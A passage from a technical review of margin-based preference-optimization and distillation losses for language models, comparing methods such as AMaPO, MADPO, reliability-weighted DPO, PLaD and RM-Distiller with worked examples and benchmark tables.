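The fraction is the number of standard deviations the pair lies below the batch mean. Multiplying by μ scales the margin with the model's current gaps, and the exponential makes the margin grow quickly for the worst pairs. Training treats *m* as a constant.

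AMaPO's margin jumps at the batch mean. With β = 2, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, a pair with a gap of 1.01 has no margin and a weight of 0.27, while a pair with a gap of 0.99 has a margin of 2.01 and a weight of 0.73. The model orders both pairs correctly, so AMaPO still gives a large weight to many pairs that the model has already learned. If the batch mean is negative, as it might be early in training, the formula reverses, so pairs above the mean get the margin and the worst pairs get none.

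The table compares AMaPO with SimPO and AlphaDPO. RM-Bench measures ranking accuracy, and in its hard pairs the better answer has the less attractive style.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: SimPO / AlphaDPO / AMaPO | RM-Bench, all pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Base | 21.5 / 17.2 / 24.3 | 56.5 / 58.4 / 58.1 | 23.5 / 25.0 / 25.4 |
| Mistral-7B, Instruct | 32.1 / 34.2 / 34.5 | 54.9 / 55.2 / 55.5 | 17.8 / 16.3 / 15.9 |
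| Llama-3-8B, Base | 22.0 / 21.7 / 26.4 | 56.9 / 58.2 / 58.6 | 23.3 / 25.6 / 25.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct | 44.7 / 46.6 / 46.1 | 55.7 / 55.0 / 56.5 | 22.4 / 23.8 / 24.0 |

AMaPO's ranking accuracy is 0.6 to 1.7 points above SimPO's. Every method does far worse than guessing on the hard pairs, so all of them still mostly reward style. AMaPO's length-controlled win rates are 1.4 to 4.4 points above SimPO's, but its raw win rates differ from SimPO's by at most 1.1 points, with standard errors above 1. The SimPO and DPO scores for Mistral are identical to those Meng and colleagues published, so the comparison may not include new runs of either method.

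Ranking accuracy improved most on answers from models that had supplied no training data. When the prompts were also new, AMaPO ordered 83.0% of pairs correctly for Mistral Base, compared with 75.9% for SimPO. For Mistral Instruct, the figures were 90.9% for AMaPO and 85.6% for SimPO. AMaPO's lead was about one point or less for the two Llama models.

The ablations offer mixed support for the diagnosis. On Llama-3-8B Base, restoring a margin for the pairs that AMaPO exempts lowered the length-controlled win rate from 26.4% to 22.3%. On the Instruct model, the same change raised the win rate from 46.1% to 48.6%, the best result of any version, though the MT-Bench score fell from 7.2 to 6.7. Removing the exponential, or both the exponential and the normalisation, also helped on that model.

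Better ranking did not reliably mean better text. When Deng and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation over 64 pairs instead of 16, accuracy on hard RM-Bench pairs rose from 24.5% to 25.8%, but the win rate fell from 27.9% to 22.1%. They also describe FocalPO, a 2025 loss that gives misordered pairs less weight, whereas AMaPO gives them more.

### β-DPO and LSC-DPO

A developer can also change the weights through β, since a larger β makes a pair lose weight sooner as its gap grows. β-DPO, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, sets β separately for each batch. As Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, describes it, the rule is

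$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta\,\bigl(1 + k(\bar h - h_0)\bigr),$$

where *h̄* is the batch's average log-probability gap relative to the reference model, *h*<sub>0</sub> is a threshold and *k* is a constant between 0 and 1. Batches with wide gaps get a high β, which restrains further widening. β-DPO also drops part of each batch, and it is most likely to keep pairs whose gap is close to *h*<sub>0</sub>.

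Rho points out that the rule has to use the same β for easy and hard pairs in a batch, and that β can become negative. With *k* = 0.6 and a threshold of 0, this happens when the average gap falls below −1.67. The loss would then train the model towards the rejected answers.

*LSC-DPO* moves β in the opposite direction. When β times the batch's average gap exceeds a target, usually 0.4, the method lowers β for the next step:

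$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t \exp\bigl(-\eta\,(\beta_t \bar h_t - 0.4)\bigr).$$

The constant η sets how fast β adjusts. If the average gap doubles, β eventually halves, and a pair with the average gap keeps a weight of σ(−0.4), or 0.40. This adjustment is meant to keep DPO's weights from shrinking as training proceeds.

Lowering β raises the weight but does not make the gradient larger, because β multiplies the weight in the gradient of the log-probabilities. If the average gap grows from 40 to 80, the coefficient for an average pair is 0.01 × 0.31 = 0.0031 with β fixed at 0.01, and 0.005 × 0.40 = 0.0020 with β lowered to 0.005. This is consistent with the measured gradients, whose average norm once the control was active was 73 for LSC-DPO and 90 for DPO.

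The relative weight of pairs depends on β. At β = 0.01, a misordered pair with a gap of −80 has 4.1 times the weight of a well-ordered pair with a gap of 160. At β = 0.005, it has only 1.9 times the weight. LSC-DPO therefore shifts gradient back towards pairs the model has already learned, which AMaPO tries to avoid.

LSC-DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO, at 22.7% versus 19.2% for Llama-3-8B and 22.1% versus 17.2% for Qwen3-8B. β-DPO scored 16.6% and 16.4%, below DPO on both models. Schedules that changed β over time without using the gaps scored between 19.1% and 20.3% on Llama, so adjusting β in response to the gaps seems to matter. The starting value of β also matters, since raising it from 0.01 to 0.8 cut LSC-DPO's score to 15.2% and DPO's to 6.6%.

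### MADPO

MADPO works on individual pairs. It first trains an ordinary reward model on the preference data, then uses that model's score gap, *h*, to weight each pair in the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{MADPO}} = -w(h)\,\log\sigma(g), \qquad w(h) = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\sigma\bigl(c(|h|)\,h\bigr)}{\sigma(h)} & \text{if } h > -\tau,\\[2mm] 1 & \text{if } h \le -\tau.\end{cases}$$

Here *g* is DPO's gap between implicit rewards. The coefficient *c* is close to a chosen maximum when the reward model gives the two answers nearly equal scores, equals 1 when the scores differ by τ, and falls towards a minimum below 1 as the difference grows further.

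The fraction makes sense if labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that a share σ(*h*) of raters prefers the first answer. Weighting changes that share to σ(*ch*) and the opposing share from σ(−*h*) to σ(−*ch*), which are the shares expected from a reward gap *c* times as wide. For pairs with gaps below τ, the policy therefore learns an exaggerated version of the reward model's preference.

MADPO has little effect on pairs with a reward gap above τ, where it is meant to restrain the policy. Unless the minimum of *c* is zero, the weight returns to 1 as the gap grows, although Rho expects the weight of a very easy pair to settle at a small value. With τ = 2 and *c* between 0.5 and 2, a pair with a reward gap of 3 gets a weight of 0.945, which lowers the optimal policy gap only from 3 to 2.94.

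### Three pairs compared

Suppose a policy and MADPO's reward model assign the same gaps to three pairs. The easy pair has a gap of 3 and the hard pair has a gap of 0.5, both correctly labelled. The mislabelled pair is the easy pair with its labels swapped, so its gap is −3. AMaPO's batch has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, with β = 2. The table shows each pair's total gradient weight, leaving out the scale of the scores. The two MADPO columns use settings from Rho's experiments.

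| Pair | Gap | Logistic loss | AMaPO | MADPO, τ = 2, c from 0.5 to 2 | MADPO, τ = 7, c from 0.25 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Mislabelled | −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.0003 |

AMaPO more than doubles the weight of the hard pair. It gives the mislabelled pair a margin of almost 15, but this barely raises that pair's weight, which is already close to the maximum.

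MADPO's second setting affects the mislabelled pair much more than the hard one. It exaggerates preferences mainly by ignoring labels that contradict the reward model. Such a label keeps its full weight only if the reward model scores the rejected response higher than the preferred one by at least τ, so the setting ignores more of these labels as τ increases.

This probably explains much of MADPO's success in its only test. Rho trained a 270-million-parameter model to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored the answers from −3 to 3, and random noise then made some of the preference labels wrong. The same classifier, without the noise, scored the results.

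| Method | Two generated reviews per pair | Half of each kind | One generated, one real negative review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.48 |
| IPO | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| β-DPO | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.76 |
| MADPO | 2.23 | 2.23 | 1.95 |

MADPO's lead over β-DPO was widest in the first column, where both reviews came from a model trained to be positive. The two reviews in a pair probably had close scores, so the noise would have reversed more of these labels. Strengthening only the pairs below τ did about as well as the full method, and raising the maximum of *c* improved every result. Rho tried several settings for MADPO and β-DPO and reported the best for each dataset, but used a single setting for DPO and IPO.

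### Hard pairs and wrong labels

The main objection to emphasising hard pairs is that mislabelled pairs can look just like them, because in both cases the model's scores contradict the label or barely support it. AMaPO treats this as an error in the model, so it applies its strongest update to a mislabelled pair, in the wrong direction. MADPO, at its stronger setting, treats it as an error in the label. It discards wrong labels, but also correct ones that the reward model has misjudged, from which the policy could have learned something new.

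There is a limit to how well any method can tell the two apart. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a detector that knows the true reward gap, sees one label and has to decide whether someone flipped it. If flips are as likely as not, the detector errs with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|\text{true gap}|}}.$$

That is 38% for a gap of 0.5 and 5% for a gap of 3. Identifying every flip in a dataset of *n* pairs requires true gaps at least of the order of log *n*, which is about 10 for 20,000 pairs and much larger than the gaps between close pairs.

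### Reliability weights

Luo and colleagues give each label an unknown reliability *w* between 0 and 1, and estimate it together with the policy. The probability of the recorded label becomes

$$P(\text{label}) = w\,\sigma(g) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-g).$$

When *w* = 1, the loss is the same as DPO's. When *w* = 0.5, the label has no influence, and when *w* = 0, the loss treats the label as reversed. A penalty on low reliability keeps *w* at 1 if the policy agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly. Past that point, *w* falls as the disagreement grows. Score gaps widen during training, so a fixed cut-off would flag more and more pairs. The method therefore measures disagreement relative to the typical spread of gaps in the data.

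A modest drop in reliability can greatly reduce a pair's gradient weight. If the typical spread is 2, the mislabelled pair from the table gets a reliability of 0.74 after one update with the settings for language models. Its gradient weight falls from 0.95 to 0.075, because the loss now allows for the label being wrong instead of the policy. The easy and hard pairs keep their ordinary weights. A correctly labelled pair that the policy misorders by 3 would lose as much weight as the mislabelled one.

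Luo and colleagues tested the method by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 preference pairs, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, as judged by a reward model. rDPO corrects for a known overall flip rate. PLC-DPO treats each pair as partly clean, partly flipped and partly tied, depending on its gap.

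| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

The win rate held up even though the method reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO did equally well while spreading its correction evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs, so accurate detection can't fully explain the result. Both methods also beat DPO on the data without added flips, perhaps because the original data already contained errors.

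Detection was much better in simulations with a simple linear model. When only clear-cut pairs had flipped labels, the method flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. Its formal guarantees apply to that kind of model and don't cover the settings used for Qwen. Random flips are also an imperfect stand-in for human mistakes. The HelpSteer3 votes suggest that people make mistakes more often when the preference is weak, and those mistakes are harder to detect, though they probably do less damage.

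### Filtering after a trial run

In *RMO*, Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) filter pairs by how their gaps change during training. They train a trial model on all the data, then remove every pair whose log-probability gap was negative at the start and fell further. If a hard pair is correctly labeled, its gap should rise as the model learns from similar pairs. If the gap falls instead, the model has probably learned the opposite preference from the rest of the data. This test uses more evidence than a single gap, but it requires an extra training run.

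A second filter removes some of the pairs whose gap is still close to zero after the trial. The printed formula would instead discard pairs with wide gaps. This looks like a sign error, because the formula would remove most of the data at the published threshold, but Ru and colleagues report removing 6%.

RMO has two further parts. It arranges the batches so that each contains a wide range of gaps, and it adds a term to the loss that rewards wider gaps:

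$$L_{\text{extra}} = \lambda\,\sigma\left(\frac{\tilde\delta - \delta}{\alpha}\right),$$

where δ is the pair's gap, δ̃ is the median gap and α sets the scale. Unlike the logistic loss, this term levels off for badly misordered pairs. It pushes hardest on pairs near the median and only weakly on those far below it, so a wrong label can't dominate.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against the same model before preference training.

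| Model | DPO | DPO with filtering | Full RMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.0% | 56.1% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.0% | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 57.1% | 59.1% | 62.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 61.3% |

Filtering helped every model, but it added only 0.0 to 1.6 points once the batches were rearranged. The raw win rates have standard errors of about 1.75 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The smallest model's win rate peaked when the filters removed 10% of the pairs. Strengthening the extra term kept improving ranking accuracy, but the win rate peaked at λ = 2. Meng and colleagues similarly saw the win rate rise and then fall as they raised SimPO's margin.

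### Selecting pairs by their rating gap

Score gaps can also be used to choose which pairs enter the dataset. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, studied this in Direct Nash Optimization, a method that repeatedly builds new preference pairs from the model's own answers. In each round, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o added one and rated them all from 0 to 6. The preferred answer needed a rating of at least 5, and the rejected answer had to score lower by at least a set gap. Training then used the ordinary DPO loss, so the rating gap did not affect a pair's initial weight.

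| Minimum rating gap | Pairs | Average rating of rejected answers | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The win rate changed by only 2.4 points when the number of pairs fell by a factor of 82. The model scored 31.7% before training, so even 1,815 pairs with very poor rejected answers were enough to produce most of the improvement.

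The threshold may still matter. In 2024, Tsai and colleagues trained each version only once and had no run without a minimum gap. A higher threshold gave the model clearer pairs but fewer updates, and the two effects may have offset each other. GPT-4o also both supplied the ratings and judged the results, so the scores may partly measure how closely the model had learned to match GPT-4o's preferences.

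## Distilling a teacher's preferences with margins

Tsai and colleagues used another model's ratings to choose their training pairs, but their loss used only which answer had won. Distillation, which trains a small student model on the outputs or judgements of a larger teacher, can pass on more of the teacher's judgement, because the teacher's scores can set how far apart the student should score two answers.

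### Comparing answers instead of imitating them

Standard distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's probability for every next token. It usually minimises the forward KL divergence, which is the average of log(teacher probability / student probability) under the teacher's distribution. A student with far fewer parameters often can't match the teacher everywhere, and minimising this divergence then pushes it to spread its probability too widely.

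Suppose the teacher gives two good answers a probability of 0.5 each and a garbled mixture of them a probability of 0. A student that gives one good answer a probability of 0.98 and the other two answers 0.01 each has a divergence of 1.62. A student that gives each of the three a probability of one third has a divergence of 0.41, although it writes the garbled answer a third of the time.

Matching the teacher's probabilities also requires access to them, and many large models are available only through interfaces that return text. A developer can still fine-tune the student on that text, but the student will copy the teacher's weak answers along with its good ones. Training on comparisons requires only pairs of answers and a judgement of which answer in each pair is better.

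In *Harnessing Pairwise Ranking Prompting Through Sample-Efficient Ranking Distillation*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained students to rank search results using labels from Google's PaLM 2-L, which either judged each document alone or compared two at a time. A two-billion-parameter Gemma student ordered 85.5% of document pairs correctly when it learned from the comparisons and 74.3% when it learned from the single judgements. The teacher's own accuracy was 87.1% with comparisons and 84.6% without, so better labels probably explain only part of the gap between the students. Comparing only 2% of the pairs was enough to reach 84.1%. The advantage of comparisons shrank to 3.3 points for a seven-billion-parameter student, and each result comes from a single training run.

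Preference pairs can improve a student even when both answers come from weaker models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on such pairs. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Imitating answers pulls a model towards their quality, whereas comparing them teaches it what makes one answer better than another.

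### PLaD: the teacher's answer against the student's

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Google dispensed with a judge altogether in *PLaD* (2024). They fine-tuned a teacher and a student on half of a dataset and had both models answer the prompts in the other half. They then marked the teacher's answer, *y*<sub>T</sub>, as preferred to the student's, *y*<sub>S</sub>, without checking either. The student trains on these pairs with one of two hinge losses:

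$$L_{\text{fixed}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - \log P_\theta(y_T\mid x) + \log P_\theta(y_S\mid x)\bigr),$$

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m\,[q(y_T) - q(y_S)] - \log P_\theta(y_T\mid x) + \log P_\theta(y_S\mid x)\bigr).$$

The first is SLiC's hinge loss without the regulariser. In the second, *q* measures an answer's similarity to a human-written reference, using the student's own internal representations. With *m* = 1, similarities of 0.8 for the teacher's answer and 0.5 for the student's give a target margin of 0.3. If the student's answer is closer to the reference, the target is negative, and the loss allows a small preference for that answer. The scaled loss therefore reduces the effect of some doubtful labels, but it needs a reference for every prompt.

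The experiments used a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 teacher with a 7-billion-parameter student, and a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo teacher with a 1.3-billion-parameter student, on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. The table shows how often a reward model preferred a model's answers to the human-written references. The last row compares the teacher's answers directly with the student's.

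| | LLaMA-2, summaries | LLaMA-2, dialogues | GPT-Neo, summaries | GPT-Neo, dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 45.3% | 27.0% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| Student before distillation | 33.4% | 25.6% | 11.5% | 8.7% |
| Matching token probabilities | 37.7% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 8.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 37.9% | 26.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Best other imitation method | 38.4% | 26.6% | 13.7% | 9.8% |
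| PLaD | 40.5% | 27.7% | 14.8% | 10.4% |
| Teacher's answer beats student's | 64.9% | 54.0% | 60.8% | 55.2% |

PLaD beat every imitation method in all four settings, though by only 0.6 to 2.1 points. It closed 59% of the gap with the teacher on LLaMA-2 summaries but 24% on GPT-Neo dialogues. The LLaMA-2 dialogue student scored 0.8 points above its teacher, but this could easily be chance because both win rates have standard errors of about 0.5 points.

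Choosing a fixed or a scaled margin hardly mattered. The fixed version's win rate ranged from 0.1 points lower to 0.4 points higher. Zhao and colleagues had also found no benefit in making SLiC's margin depend on similarity.

### How often the teacher's answer is better

In the last row of the table, the reward model disagreed with 35% to 46% of the labels, which casts doubt on PLaD's assumption that the teacher's answer is better than the student's. However, that reward model agrees with human labels only about 70% of the time, and its mistakes pull the figures towards 50%. If its mistakes are random, about 40% of the labels for the LLaMA-2 dialogue pairs and 15% for the summary pairs would still be wrong.

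In a further test, the researchers used a reward model to reorder a growing share of the pairs. Win rates rose only slightly, even though a reward model also judged the results, which should have favoured the reordered pairs. The small gain suggests that the unchecked labels were good enough.

One reason may be that these errors are systematic. Every label favours the teacher, so the student learns whatever distinguishes the teacher's writing from its own. This improves the student's answers as long as the teacher is better on average, but the student will also learn any distinctive features of the teacher's writing that are irrelevant to quality.

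In a control experiment on labels of this kind, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a three-billion-parameter model, which raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, training lowered the score to 63.2. Both changes are small, but their directions fit the idea that model size is a noisy guide to quality.

The assumption weakens as the student catches up, because PLaD creates its pairs only once. Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, generate new pairs at every training step. Their teacher is the same model as the student, with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The loss is DPO's with this teacher as the reference model:

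$$L_{\text{PBSD}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\Delta_\theta - \beta\Delta_{\text{teacher}}\bigr).$$

The target margin is β times the teacher's log-probability gap. The method had the best average score among comparable methods in mathematics and tool-use tests. Yu and colleagues derive it from an objective whose optimum is better than the teacher, but labels that always favour the teacher's answer can't guide the student to that optimum. If the student matched the teacher exactly, both answers would come from the same distribution, every pair would have a weight of 0.5, and the updates would cancel on average.

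### RM-Distiller: learning from the teacher's scores

PLaD learns from answers that the teacher writes. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher mainly as a critic and trains a small reward model instead of a text generator. The teacher is GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B, and the student is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The method has three components.

To make a refined pair, the teacher explains what is wrong with a rejected answer and changes as little of it as possible to make it better. In one example, an answer recommends `L[0]` for the last element of a Python list, and the refined version changes only the index, to `L[-1]`. The two answers have the same length and style, so the student can't use those to tell which is better. The training set includes both the refined pairs and the original ones.

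**Score gaps.** The teacher rates answers from 1 to 10, and the student learns to reproduce the difference. With *g* for the student's score gap and *t* for the teacher's, the loss is

$$L = (g - t)^2.$$

Zhou and colleagues call this "margin-aware", but *t* is an exact value for the gap and not a minimum.

The student is also trained with a language-modelling term, which teaches it to predict the teacher's answers using a likelihood loss and, where token probabilities are available, a KL penalty. This term is meant to keep the student from losing its general language ability while it learns to score.

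The teacher had trouble rating refined pairs and often gave both answers the same score. Showing it the rejected answer's earlier score and its own explanation of that answer's faults raised the student's RewardBench score from 75.8 to 78.7. This context may also lead the teacher to exaggerate the improvement. The researchers dropped refined pairs whose scores differed by 3 points or less, although cut-offs from 0 to 4 all gave RewardBench scores between 79.0 and 80.2.

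### One pair taught by a label, a margin and an exact gap

Suppose a teacher rates the correct answer in the Canberra pair 5 out of 5 and "Sydney." 2 out of 5. The developer can use these ratings in several ways:

- A label records only that the correct answer won, and the student trains with the plain logistic loss.
- A target margin of 3 goes inside the logistic loss.
- A soft label converts the gap into a probability, σ(3) = 95%, which the student learns to predict.
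- An exact gap of 3 becomes the target of a squared error.

The table shows how strongly each loss widens (positive) or narrows (negative) the student's gap. The signs are comparable between columns, but the sizes aren't, because a developer can rescale each loss.

| Student's gap | Label | Target margin | Soft label | Exact gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
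| 6 | 0.002 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −6 |

A preference label gives the order of two responses but not the distance between their scores. A target margin adds a minimum distance, though the logistic loss still weakly pushes the scores apart beyond it. Only the teacher's soft label and exact score gap also set a maximum, and training on the exact gap enforces it far more strongly.

Geng and colleagues showed how far a model can go when the loss sets no maximum. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with DPO to prefer answers with three bold section headings to answers with two, and its average number of headings per answer rose from 5.9 to 81.1. Fine-tuning on the three-heading answers lowered the average to 4.4. They didn't test a loss with a maximum, so we don't know how much one would have helped.

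Zhou and colleagues compared all four signals on answers to 10,000 prompts, using the same teacher's judgements. The first four rows below use the original pairs, and the last two add the other components of RM-Distiller one at a time.

| Training signal | GPT-4o: RewardBench | GPT-4o: RM-Bench | Qwen3-14B: RewardBench | Qwen3-14B: RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 70.3 | 55.9 | 71.8 | 56.7 |
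| Target margin | 70.4 | 56.3 | 72.8 | 60.2 |
| Soft label | 71.6 | 56.8 | 72.5 | 57.9 |
| Exact gap | 72.7 | 57.3 | 75.7 | 59.5 |
| Exact gap, refined pairs added | 76.8 | 58.8 | 78.7 | 61.5 |
| Full RM-Distiller | 79.5 | 61.1 | 80.2 | 62.7 |

The exact gap was best in three of the four columns, and the target margin was slightly better in the fourth. Better pairs and the language-modelling term together improved results more than switching from labels to exact gaps did. Gaps had no clear advantage over absolute scores. With GPT-4o as the teacher, a student that learned to predict each answer's rating separately scored 74.5 on RewardBench, compared with 72.7 for the exact gap. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, predicting ratings separately scored 74.0, compared with 75.7 for the exact gap.

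Target margins looked much better on a dataset with reliable existing labels, where they raised the RewardBench score from 73.8 to 78.6 with GPT-4o's ratings and to 79.9 with Qwen3-14B's. However, Zhou and colleagues kept only pairs on which the teacher agreed with the existing label. They report the same plain-loss score for both teachers, so the plain loss was probably trained without this filter, and the filter may account for some of the gain.

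The full method also produced a better reward model for reinforcement learning. Llama-3-8B policies trained on Anthropic's prompts with three algorithms had length-controlled win rates of 16.9% to 20.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 14.3% to 18.3% when the reward model had learned from labels alone. When the reward model was trained on only 1,000 prompts, its RewardBench advantage grew to 25.8 points for GPT-4o and 11.8 for Qwen3-14B. The full method changes all three components at once, so these comparisons don't isolate the benefit of exact gaps.

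### Exact gaps for a language model

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, apply the same squared error to a policy. The teacher is a reward model *r*, and the student's scores are DPO's implicit rewards *s*:

$$L_{\text{distill}} = \Bigl(\bigl[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr] - \bigl[s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2)\bigr]\Bigr)^2.$$

The pair needs no label because a negative reward gap trains the policy to favour the second answer. IPO is the special case in which every labelled pair has the same target.

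The loss is zero when the policy's log-probability gap equals the reference gap plus the reward gap divided by β. The reference gap for the Canberra pair is −5, so with a reward gap of 3 and β = 0.5, the policy's gap should be −5 + 3/0.5 = 1.

DPO instead lets the gap grow without limit when each pair has only one label. This problem led Azar and colleagues to propose IPO. Fisch and colleagues study a simplified model in which every answer has its own parameter and appears in only one pair. They prove that, in this model, some policies that minimise DPO's loss give almost all their probability to text outside the dataset.

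Regressing onto the teacher's margin keeps the loss from pushing the gap between two answers toward infinity, but each pair still sets only the difference between their log-probabilities, so both answers could become less likely together. The minimum of the loss would be exactly the optimum of the RLHF objective if the data covered every possible answer, but a real dataset covers only a tiny fraction of them.

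Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, match probabilities instead of gaps. In their method, Preference-Aligned Distillation (PAD), the student writes four answers to a prompt, and the student and teacher each score every answer by its average log-probability per token, as SimPO does. An extension of the Bradley-Terry model turns each model's scores into a probability for each of the 24 possible orders of the answers, and the loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

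With two answers, this loss is lowest when the student's gap equals the teacher's, just as with regression. But squared error penalizes a student gap of 0 where the teacher's is 1 as much as a gap of 6 where the teacher's is 7. PAD barely penalizes the second error, because moving from 6 to 7 changes the predicted preference by less than 0.2 percentage points, while moving from 0 to 1 changes it from 50% to 73%.

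The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge.

| Method | Gemma-2, 9B teaching 2B | Llama-3, 8B teaching 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 39.5% | 27.8% |
| Matching token probabilities | 41.7% | 29.1% |
| DPO on the teacher's labels | 43.8% | 31.4% |
| SimPO on the teacher's labels | 44.9% | 32.7% |
| PAD, teacher's ranking only | 46.1% | 32.7% |
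| PAD, teacher's probabilities | 49.6% | 33.6% |
| Teacher | 55.3% | 37.0% |

Learning the probabilities instead of just the ranking added 3.5 points for Gemma and 0.9 for Llama. The choice of teacher had a much larger effect. When the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model taught the Llama student, the win rate rose from 33.6% to 52.0%, and even plain DPO reached 49.4%. PAD works across model families with different vocabularies, but it needs the teacher's token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models as teachers.

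### When the teacher's gap is wrong

The teacher's exact gap contains more information than a label, so it can also introduce more error. Suppose the teacher's gap is 3 but the true gap is 0.5. Using 3 as a margin or as a regression target pushes the student's scores too far apart, while a plain label is unaffected because it doesn't include the size of the gap. If the true gap is 6, the margin does little harm because it allows gaps wider than 3, but regression trains the student to match 3.

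Regression has an advantage when the teacher gets the order wrong. If the teacher mistakenly prefers "Sydney." by 1 point, regression stops increasing the student's preference for it at 1 point, while training on a label would keep increasing it. Teachers probably misorder close pairs most often, and those pairs have the smallest target margins.

Gu and colleagues found that correcting the teacher's scores mattered more than whether the student learned from rankings or probabilities. A model's log-probabilities partly reflect how common a phrasing is, so "pros and cons" scores higher than "cons and pros". To correct for this, the researchers also showed the teacher all four answers as a multiple-choice question and based most of each answer's score on the probability that the teacher picked its letter. Without this correction, the Gemma student's win rate was 40.4% with rankings and 41.6%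 with probabilities. The correction raised these to 46.1% and 49.6%, so the advantage of probabilities grew from 1.2 points to 3.5.

A reward model can have a systematic bias that no such correction removes. Fisch and colleagues respond by training several reward models and using the loss

$$L = \min_i L_{\text{distill}}(r_i) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right).$$

For each small batch, the policy learns from whichever reward model it already matches best. The KL term favours reward models that require little change from the reference model.

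This loss comes from the cautious aim of improving on the reference model even according to the least favourable reward model. The derivation swaps a maximum and a minimum, which is valid only if the set of reward models includes every mixture of its members. A set of five separate models doesn't meet this condition. If two reward models have opposite gaps on a pair, the cautious choice is to leave the policy where it started, but with a small γ, the loss lets the policy follow either model.

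The method still helped when the training data had a deliberate length bias. Fisch and colleagues used a reward model as the source of true preferences for Reddit summaries and built training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases. When the longer summary won at most half the time, every method that used regression beat DPO and IPO, and the version with five reward models generally did best. On data biased towards short summaries, the policy often matched a reward model with the opposite bias. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, a single reward model did best.

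This success depended on knowing which bias to vary. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers had added no bias, the version with five reward models won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%, and the version with one reward model won and lost equally often. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training run brought no gain, probably because its members made the same errors.

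## How the loss determines the model's confidence in a preference

Unlike a teacher's scores, an ordinary preference label doesn't show how much better one option is than the other. Training on such labels still favours a particular gap between the model's scores for the two options, and the size of that gap depends on how often annotators disagree and which loss the developer chooses. Developers often convert the gap into a probability with the sigmoid, following the Bradley-Terry model, so two models trained on the same labels can appear to differ in confidence only because their losses differ.

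### The best gap for a divided pair

Let *p* be the fraction of annotators who prefer the first of two answers, which is also how *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) measures a preference. Let *g* be the first answer's score minus the second's. An annotator who prefers the first answer contributes a loss of ℓ(*g*), and one who prefers the second contributes ℓ(−*g*), so the average loss is

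$$R(g) = p\,\ell(g) + (1-p)\,\ell(-g).$$

For the plain logistic loss, the slope of *R* is σ(*g*) − *p*. The slope is zero when σ(*g*) = *p*, so the gap that minimizes *R* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) note in *Differential Voting* that this is the only minimum when *p* is strictly between 0 and 1.

With a target margin, the loss asks for a lead of *m* for whichever answer the annotator chose. The slope is then zero when *p*σ(*m* − *g*) = (1 − *p*)σ(*m* + *g*). This is a quadratic equation in e<sup>g</sup>, and its positive solution gives

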